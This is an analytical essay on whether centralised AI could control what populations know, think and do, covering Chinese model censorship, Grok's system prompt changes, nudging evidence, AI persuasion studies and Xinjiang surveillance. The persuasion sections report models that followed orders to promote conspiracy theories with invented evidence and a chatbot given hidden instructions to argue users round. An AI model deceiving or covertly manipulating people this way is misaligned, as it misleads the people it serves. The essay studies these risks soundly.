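Chatbots give their owners more ways to intervene. During training, people or other models rate draft answers, and the model learns to produce the kind that scores well. If raters reward it for declining certain questions, it will decline them. The owner can also write a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and change it in minutes. A separate filter can block an answer after the model has written it. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so the search ranking influences the answer.

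China regulates several of these steps. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites a 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee that forbids generated content that violates "core socialist values". It requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Developers need another 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that refused every question about politics would fail, so developers have to train it to give acceptable answers.

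In a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist. It is hard to know whether someone trained the model to avoid the truth or it had little accurate text about him to learn from, but the user is misinformed either way.

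The study compared models that are now old, so the rates have probably changed. But the gap is too wide to be explained by different judgments about which questions are sensitive. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Pan and Xu's study is better evidence, because the center is part of a rival government.

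Others can undo some of this censorship. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Doing so avoids the filter in DeepSeek's app but not the refusals the model learned in training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions on about 300 censored topics and released it publicly. Most people never look for such a version, and to reach users in China it would still have to get past the national firewall.

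### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models that it does not regulate. In a 2025 working paper on Chinese state media, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of state-coordinated news in a public collection of Chinese-language text of the kind developers use for training. Commercial models could also complete distinctive propaganda phrases from memory, more readily than phrases from other documents.

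Neither finding proves that the propaganda changed any answers, so the researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on state media. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answers were more positive about China's government. Someone abroad who asks an American chatbot about China in Chinese may therefore get a somewhat official picture of the country, even though nobody at the company intended it. Censorship also contributes, because when a government removes critical articles, its own material makes up a larger share of what models can learn from.

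Russia has apparently tried to do the same by flooding the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. That August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. NewsGuard included leading questions and prompts from someone trying to produce disinformation, which probably explains part of the difference. Alyukov's group found that chatbots referred to Pravda sites mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had written little about, so flooding the web seems to work best on obscure questions, where few people would notice a wrong answer.

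### Governments and owners in democracies

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Mitra and colleagues see it as an attempt to force AI companies to conform to his administration's ideology, and mention it alongside the Chinese rules. The comparison is partly fair, because both governments want to decide which political ideas a model's output may contain. The order singles out concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias.

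But the order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and it lets suppliers meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model. It does not stop Americans from using a chatbot that the president dislikes, whereas the Chinese rules apply to services for the public. The danger to the public is more indirect, because a company that sells to the government may prefer to train one model for all its customers, and then a condition in a federal contract would influence the answers everyone gets. Although the order requires neutrality, somebody in the government has to decide what counts as neutral, and a future president could use the same contracting power to favour very different ideas.

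Owners can change a chatbot's answers faster than governments can. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began promoting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. Mitra and colleagues note that Musk himself had helped spread this conspiracy theory. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Nazi posts, and the company withdrew the instruction. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok and found that by July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them.

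Users noticed the two scandals within hours because the posts were public and grotesque. The gradual move to the right better illustrates how an owner might steer what people know. It took a newspaper with access to several versions to measure the shift, and a user who asked one question on one day had nothing to compare the answer with. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, which makes changes to the prompts easier to spot but does not show what the company rewards in training. Mitra and colleagues regard this lack of transparency as one reason that protecting models from their owners is inherently difficult.

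### From one answer to a whole population

Chatbots are becoming a normal way to find information. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) reports that searching for information is now the main use of generative AI in France. Ten search results from ten publishers show a reader that several accounts exist. A chatbot combines them into one, and if most people use the same few models, a handful of companies decide which details to leave out. Without saying anything false, a model could answer every question about a minister and never mention a corruption inquiry unless someone asked about it by name.

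Media research offers some reassurance. Badouard cites work by Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, which found that the media influence most people indirectly, through friends and relatives who follow the news and talk about it. People would then still hear about what a chatbot left out if even a few people in each circle read something else. Suppose a person has five independent sources, each with a 30% chance of mentioning the inquiry. The chance of hearing about it from at least one is 83%, and it falls only to 76% if one source goes silent. But if the search engine, the feed, the chatbot and the local news site all rely on the same model, they may all leave it out. Only the fifth source would remain, and the chance would fall to 30%.

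Competing models help for the same reason, as long as they didn't pick up the same omissions from the same training text. Open-weight models are a stronger safeguard against an owner who changes his mind, because he can't recall copies that other people already have. But both depend on people wanting a second answer, and the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang found in 2019 that this is a serious weakness. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past China's internet censorship. Nearly half never activated them, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Many students formed a lasting habit of reading such sites only after the researchers encouraged them to for a few months, and their knowledge and opinions then changed considerably.

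Censorship can backfire when people notice it. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, millions of people got tools to evade the block, according to a study by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts. Many went on to join Twitter and Facebook, which had been blocked for years. These users knew the government had taken away something they wanted. They would have no such loss to react to if a chatbot left out a fact they didn't know, without saying so.

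Controlling what a whole population knows would therefore take less than perfect censorship but far more than control of one popular chatbot. The controller would need every widely used search engine, feed and model to omit the same things, and would have to make foreign services and uncensored copies inconvenient enough that few people used them. It would also need power over publication, because a free press would report the omitted facts and people would pass them on in conversation. Even then, it could not hide some facts that people see for themselves, such as rising food prices, although it might hide a massacre in a distant province.

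China comes closest to meeting these conditions, with many competing companies that follow one set of rules. A single censor with power over all the AIs would be enough, even without the single controlling AI that the manifesto imagined. To get the same result in a democracy, somebody would first have to silence the press and shut out rival models, and people would notice.

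## Control over what people think

A government controls what people think if, for example, it lets them read about a corruption inquiry but convinces them that foreign enemies invented it. Hiding the inquiry would control only what they know. The second part of premise 4 is that a centralised AI could control what a whole population thinks. According to the manifesto, this process had already begun, the trend was from programming computers to "programming people", and personal data would supply the means.

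### Nudging, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a city wants its residents to support a road toll. Sending them figures on traffic and air pollution, with the sources, would be persuasion, because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Holding a consultation with the "support" box already ticked would be a nudge, because anyone can untick the box. Inventing a study would be manipulation, because it deceives people. Working out which parents are anxious and sending them frightening late-night messages about their children's lungs would also be manipulation, because it bypasses their judgement.

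Real cases often overlap. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. By this test, the ticked box might manipulate residents who don't notice it and merely nudge those who do. But the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports research showing that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when told about it. Whether they already wanted the option does matter. If that is right, the ticked box will mostly collect support from people who rather liked the toll and convert few opponents.

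In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung described how big nudging could adapt to each person over time, which she called the "hypernudge". In the road toll case, the city's app would record which messages a resident opens, how long she reads and what she searches for afterwards. Software would use her record and those of similar people to predict which of several hundred messages is most likely to persuade her. The app would send that message, record her reaction and use it to correct the prediction for her and everyone like her. If the message failed, the app would try a different one the next day, which a printed leaflet cannot do.

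The loop can learn only from what it can measure, though. An app can record within seconds whether someone opened a message, but not whether she changed her mind. If it treats clicks as a sign of agreement, it will get better at producing clicks, and it will count an outrageous message as a success even when opponents open it only to complain.

### How well nudges work

Researchers have tested nudges in thousands of trials. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined several hundred results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of people who were not nudged.

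The average is probably far too high. Journals prefer trials that find an effect, and many of the others are never published. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, which often takes luck, so published small trials tend to exaggerate the effect. Statisticians can check for this by comparing the effects reported in small and large trials, or by estimating how many insignificant results are missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied many such models to the same data and gave more weight to those that predicted the data best. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also reanalysed the data, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes their result.

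Wider reviews show a similar fall. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 6,327 trials of nudges, financial incentives and "boosts", which teach people to make better decisions. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a review by Hu and colleagues that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudging.

| Review | Average effect before correction (standard deviations) | After correction |
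|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.004 |

These corrections can be too large, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and their own average stayed at 0.29 under a different method. Maier and colleagues' title also sounds stronger than their result. In their main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges work on average, so they don't support either conclusion. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 and the data were about three times as likely if nudges work than if they don't.

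Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging the effects of such different interventions is meaningless, whether or not one corrects for bias. It singles out a study in which shoppers learned that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones, and the organic share supposedly rose from 25% to 76%. The objection matters for big nudging because a planner would test hundreds of nudges and keep the best, rather than use an average one. However, the best performer in hundreds of noisy tests is usually partly lucky, so it will tend to work less well than it did in testing when she uses it on everyone.

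Government trials avoid much of the problem because researchers can obtain the complete record, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial by two large American "nudge units", 126 trials covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points, for example from 17.5% to 18.9%. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, or 6.4 with the banana data excluded. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

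Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate*, written by an employee of one of those units, treats the 1.4 points as proof that nudges have real effects. That seems fair, and a cheap letter that moves 1.4% of 23 million people is worth sending. But an effect that small doesn't amount to programming people. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) links the weaker effects at scale partly to motivation, since nudges do less for people who had little wish to act. Substitution is another reason, because a clinic's reminder may look successful when it attracts patients who would otherwise have gotten the same vaccine at a pharmacy.

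The government trials mostly tested letters and reminders and left out defaults, such as automatic enrolment, which are probably the strongest nudges. But defaults are poor evidence for control over thought, because a worker whom the government enrols in a pension scheme saves more without necessarily forming any opinion about saving. Hardly any of the trials kept adjusting nudges to each individual either, so they can't rule out that big nudging works much better. Chatbot experiments are more relevant, because they measure opinions directly and some test the use of personal data.

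### Whether it helps to know the person

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science that December, reports the largest test of AI persuasion so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4.5 moved people's ratings 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

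To find out what makes a model persuasive, the researchers varied its size, its instructions, what it knew about the participant and its post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers. In one kind of post-training, they used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

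| Change | Extra movement on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Different post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

Personal information had the smallest effect on persuasion, and no method of using it added more than one point. This is evidence against the manifesto, which treated knowledge of the individual as the main means of influence. Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive is quite close to one turn of Yeung's loop, and it worked almost as well without personal data. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone trying to manipulate people may not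 need the biggest computers.

Personalisation may still matter, for two reasons. First, the models received only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, with some methods, nine facts such as age and party. The concern in the manifesto was years of purchases, movements and private messages, which might reveal more. Second, a chatbot given no information in advance still gets information about people as they talk. If someone objects that a toll would hurt nurses on night shifts, it can respond immediately. The experiment shows that a file of basic facts adds little to a conversation, but adapting to the person could still be part of why conversations work better than leaflets.

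The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, and more of those claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were apparently a by-product of making many claims, since instructing a model to fabricate information produced more false claims but no more persuasion. A model that must produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes, rather than choose the best five, will probably run out of good ones.

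### Beating the debaters

AI models changed people's opinions more than expert human debaters did in a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They argued by text with strangers, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

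The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at a debater's pace. It then did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points.

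That result suggests that the models persuade by offering more information, rather than by exploiting a weakness in human psychology that champion debaters had missed. They make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. But the researchers reduced length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more, and the number of claims may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how expert the writer seems.

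There was almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the reader suspected lies. This makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A chatbot that lists 37 claims has given reasons that a person can inspect, but nobody can check them all in the 14 minutes these conversations typically last.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. It persuaded participants to give away about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional charity fundraisers persuaded them to give 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on opinions also faded. In the conversations that the researchers followed up after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

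### Making people believe false things

All of this is more worrying because truth does not seem to have an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The standard version complied just as readily with instructions to promote the theory and was about as persuasive.

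One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after the standard GPT-4o presented invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average, corrections also left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. However, the corrections came straight after the deception, and a government that controlled every chatbot would have no reason to provide them.

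When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, and it lowered belief about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began presenting facts. When it did promote one, it misled people with true statements. For example, it could mention a real meeting between two officials and leave out the ordinary reason for it. Fact-checkers can do little about this because each statement is true.

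Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of order. But the developer or its government decides whether to build one, and premise 4 is about a controller who would not want to.

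People were more careful about what they would say in public. After a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, the percentage of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, that percentage rose by at most 9 points, and even that rise could be due to chance. People may privately find a conspiracy theory more plausible but not want their friends to know, which would slow its spread from person to person.

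### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments have an obvious weakness. The researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic, whereas ordinary users ask a chatbot for recipes or for help with emails and holiday plans.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it in daily life. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but one of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

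Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with covert argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point change could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

In the covert campaign, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to influence never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of them had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. They had picked basic income because it comes up easily when people talk about jobs and money. Questions about abortion made up only 0.04% of conversations, so a covert campaign on that subject would have very few chances to raise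 it.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Being in the covert group raised a user's chance of receiving an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on users who received an argument as a result was about 0.068 (0.034 divided by 0.51). That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, typically 54 words over a whole conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and users were usually thinking about something else. The effect probably also faded with time. It was 0.099 among people who had talked about a suitable topic within a day of the final survey, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

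A campaigner could make the chatbot push harder, but people would notice. Users in the covert group already rated the service as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but they earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, so their usage is weak evidence of what paying customers would do.

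The trial is the best evidence so far on the effects of a company secretly changing a popular chatbot's instructions, and it is reassuring about that case. But the instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model specifically to persuade. They skipped a planned survey four weeks later because the first effect was so small, which means nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

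### From one conversation to a country

The average change in opinion across a population is roughly the effect of one conversation, multiplied by the share of people who have it and by the share of the effect that remains when it matters.

In the 2026 debating experiments, the effect was 12.9 points on the 100-point scale, of which 1.9 points, or about 15%, remained after a median of ten months. The share of adults reached has to be a guess. This estimate assumes that 10% would willingly discuss a given policy with a chatbot, and that a government able to make such conversations compulsory would reach 90%. The 10% is generous, since Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

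| Who has the conversation | When | Calculation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by choice | Ten months before the vote | 12.9 × 0.10 × 0.15 | 0.2 points |
| 10%, by choice | Just before the vote | 12.9 × 0.10 × 1 | 1.3 points |
| 90%, by order | Ten months before the vote | 12.9 × 0.90 × 0.15 | 1.7 points |
| 90%, by order | Just before the vote | 12.9 × 0.90 × 1 | 11.6 points |

These points measure agreement rather than votes. If many people are undecided, a small shift in agreement can move a larger share of people past the midpoint of the scale. In the field experiment, the open conversation moved opinion by about 12% of the scale but changed the share of supporters by 21 percentage points. At that rate, a 1.3-point shift in agreement could change support by about 2 percentage points, enough to decide a close referendum.

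The calculation assumes that reluctant people are as persuadable as volunteers, which is doubtful. It also assumes that nobody argues the other side. An equally good chatbot making the opposite case to the same people would roughly cancel the effect. Finally, it assumes that each person has only one conversation. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If people had one conversation a month, each effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, and the remaining effects accumulated, the lasting change would approach 8.6 points per person (12.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6), measured at its lowest point, just before the next conversation. No experiment has tested whether the effects accumulate this way. In the field trial, users with more openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many but moved no further, so repeating a weak message may achieve very little.

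### Monopolies, companions and children

A state that controlled every chatbot could argue openly, because dissatisfied users would have nowhere else to go, so it would avoid the problem that defeated the covert campaign. It could require a ten-minute chatbot conversation about national policy before renewing a driving licence, and prevent rival chatbots from offering counterarguments. The effect of the open conversation would then be a better guide than the 0.034.

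But the participants in that conversation had no reason to fear the chatbot. People who know a government is recording their answers may agree with it out of caution, like the residents of the German town who feigned enthusiasm for the Nazis. Neither the government nor Yeung's loop could easily tell fear from conviction. If the software treated every expression of agreement as success, it would learn to frighten people into agreeing. Distrust would also weaken persuasion. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison reported in 2026 that language models persuade people less when the models seem politically biased.

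Years of exposure could have different effects from weeks of exposure. Some repeated nudges have lasting effects. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research on reports that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. After the reports stopped, their effect declined by only 10 to 20% per year. But energy use is a habit, and a political opinion may not last as well when the news keeps changing.

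An AI companion, a chatbot that someone treats as a friend or partner, would have many more chances to influence its user than a tool for writing emails. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but frequent users were harder. A companion's user is likely to both trust AI and use it often, so the existing evidence doesn't settle how persuasive a companion could be. Affection could also make the user overlook a bias that would put off an ordinary customer.

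The most serious gap in these experiments is that they studied only adults. There is some historical evidence of what a state can do with a monopoly over children's education. In 2017, Davide Cantoni and colleagues reported that a new Chinese school curriculum made students view China's government more favourably and free markets more sceptically. The curriculum had reached different provinces in different years, so they could compare similar students who had used the old and new textbooks. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2015 that, half a century later, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still markedly more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The effect was greatest where antisemitism had been common before the Nazis took power, so indoctrination apparently worked best on beliefs that children also met at home. Through schools, both governments had a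 captive audience for years, which no experiment with chatbots has had.

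## Control over what people do

The last part of premise 4 is that a centralised AI would control how people act. A government that fails to change people's beliefs may still change their behaviour, because behaviour is easier to see and punish. The manifesto's main example was China's citizen score, but the social credit system China built has turned out very different. The country's harshest surveillance, in Xinjiang, runs on a separate platform that police began using only after the manifesto appeared.

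### From a camera to a punishment

Suppose a government wants to keep people away from a demonstration. A camera films a woman in the square. Software reduces her face to a list of numbers, compares it with those from everyone's identity photographs and returns the closest match. A database links her name to her phone, her job and the people she calls. A rule or a score then determines how suspicious she is. The police might visit her, or a ticket machine might block her from buying a train ticket. Blocking the purchase takes the government almost no effort, because no officer has to do anything.

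Any step in this chain can fail. She might wear a mask, the software might match her with somebody else, or an overworked officer might ignore the alert. But the chain doesn't have to work every time to deter her. If going to the demonstration is worth £100 to her and the fine is £2,000, she will stay at home once she thinks the chance of a fine is above 5%. Her decision depends on what she believes about the cameras, so a broken camera deters her as much as a working one until she hears that it's broken.

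Jeremy Bentham used the same principle in the panopticon, a prison he designed in the late 18th century. Its inmates could not see whether a guard was in the central tower, so they had to behave as if one always was. Vague rules strengthen the effect. A man who knows that WhatsApp is forbidden can delete it and carry on as before, but if he doesn't know what the police are looking for, he will avoid anything that might look suspicious.

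### One score for every citizen

According to the box on China in Scientific American's version of the manifesto, the citizen score depends on what people click, whether their conduct is politically correct and how their friends behave, which makes everyone a part-time informer.

China has no such score. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee describes the real system as fragmented, barely digitised and aimed mainly at businesses. A Stanford research brief, SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, divides it into four parts: blacklists for serious violations of the law, a government register of financial credit, commercial scores from technology firms, and local schemes in which city governments reward and punish behaviour. Only 19 of about 330 cities have a local scheme. The brief summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of the broadest local scheme,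 in a city of a million people that they call Meritown to hide its identity.

| | Manifesto's citizen score | Court blacklist | Company records | Meritown's score (2019 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on it | Every citizen | People who defy a court judgment | Businesses | Every adult in the city |
| What counts | Clicks, political conduct, friends | The judgment they have not obeyed | Registration, taxes, breaches of rules | 389 listed kinds of behaviour |
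| Consequences | Loans, jobs, visas | No flights, high-speed trains or luxury goods | Loans, public funds, closer supervision | Cheaper heating at the top, police monitoring at the bottom |

The manifesto's description most resembles Sesame Credit, a commercial score from Alibaba's finance business that took some account of customers' purchases and contacts. Brussee considers it only indirectly related to the government's system, and China's central bank refused it a credit licence. But the manifesto was right that the government was interested in scoring people. In late 2016, a year after the manifesto was published, China's State Council said it would explore scoring personal integrity, and some cities were already trying it. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, while Suzhou planned penalties for cheating in online games.

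Meritown came closest to what the manifesto describes. Each adult began with 1,000 points and belonged to one of eight grades, from AAA to D. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which officials dislike even though it is legal. Everything counted toward one score, so 300 hours of volunteering cancelled out abusing a family member. Officials could also adapt the score to whatever the current campaign required. During the pandemic, for example, the city quickly added a penalty for not wearing a mask.

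Even there, the data came from banks, the traffic police and neighbourhood staff who reported things like how people disposed of their rubbish. It did not include what people clicked on or who their friends were. Two thirds of the punishable acts already broke some law or regulation. The government scrutinised its own employees most closely. They lost points for playing cards at work and had to volunteer every year to remain eligible for promotion.

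In 2019 China's central government said that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and it added further restrictions in December 2021. Brussee says that the surviving schemes offer only rewards, like an airline's loyalty programme, and that few people use them. Liu and Rona-Tas did their fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, so their findings mostly describe Meritown before the tighter rules.

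Official texts since then have focused on business. Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025) reports that a national platform held 80.7 billion records on 180 million business entities. A guideline that spring called for a unified system covering "all types of entities", but Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that it still contained no universal score. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes a further document, which is about rating companies. The government published a draft social credit law in November 2022, but the legislature had not passed it as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

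### What remains coercive

The courts' blacklist is the part of China's social credit system that most restricts ordinary people. Courts publish the names of people who defy judgments, and China Daily reports that they work with transport authorities to stop those people from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Courts added 1.033 million entries in the first half of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). The list shrank in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade*, and it shrank again in 2025. But the pressure on companies is growing. A firm the government classifies as seriously dishonest can lose access to public funds, tax incentives and the securities market, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*.

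Courts in democracies also punish people who ignore their rulings, and a debtor can find out why he is on the list and get off it by paying. The greater danger is that China's courts are not independent. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found he could not buy a plane ticket, because a court had blacklisted him after a defamation case in which it judged his apology insincere. Blacklisting him did not require scoring his online activity. Daum points out in *Untrustworthy* that China has neither free media nor independent courts to check the police, so its government meets fewer obstacles when it experiments with technology.

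The manifesto was therefore wrong about how the system works and about it already covering everyone. It was right that a government could use records to restrict travel and business without sending anyone to prison. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's warning that the system could become a means of mass surveillance if the government added AI to it.

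### The Xinjiang platform

In Xinjiang, in China's far west, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the whole population, including about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's police app in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

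The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives records of visitors to schools and housing estates, and apparently of parcel deliveries, electricity use and petrol purchases. Officials add more details during home visits, including a resident's blood type and height. The platform files each person's data under their identity number.

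Some departures from the expected pattern trigger a flag, such as using somebody else's phone, using more electricity than normal, staying abroad "too long" or leaving one's registered district without permission. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also treats people as suspicious if they avoid their neighbours or seldom use their front door, and it directs officers to investigate the relatives of anyone with a new phone number.

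When the platform flags someone, it sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questions the person or their family, may search their phones, and records whether the person needs further investigation. Officials then decide what to do, and might stop the person from leaving the district or send them to a "political education" camp. Credible estimates at the time put the number of people in the camps at up to a million.

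A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for more than 2,000 detentions. Some entries list being young as a reason. Human Rights Watch's *China big data program targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a woman whom the platform flagged for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number, and her sister answered. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of the detentions, and did not accuse even those people of planning or supporting violence.

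Flags often led directly to detention. A police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, covers one week in June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

Social credit had little to do with these detentions. To verify that the Aksu list was genuine, Human Rights Watch compared the nearly 200 detainee identity numbers it could check with the courts' blacklist, the best-known blacklist in the social credit system. It found only two matches.

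### Simple rules and tired officials

Much of the Xinjiang platform seems to apply simple rules rather than learn from past cases. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate. Sania and colleagues conclude that such rules, rather than learned predictions, determined detentions. Human Rights Watch was more cautious because it examined the app but not the central system, and could not tell how far that system used more advanced analysis. Rules are still the better-supported explanation, since nearly all the reasons in the Aksu list are single facts that a rule would catch. The cameras do use AI to recognise faces and number plates, so AI matters more for finding people than for deciding whom to detain.

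Crude rules were good enough for the authorities in Xinjiang because they weren't trying to be accurate. Officials there wrote in documents that everyone "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and an official told Human Rights Watch that there were quotas for arrests, which police filled with drunkards, people who argued in the street and people they considered lazy. Better predictions would have been no use to officers filling these quotas. In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials regarded a wrongly flagged applicant as an error.

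The system also needed many people. Since 2014 the region has sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households, and some stay in Muslim families' homes. Because these officials might slack off, the app scores them on their tasks and records their location when they file information.

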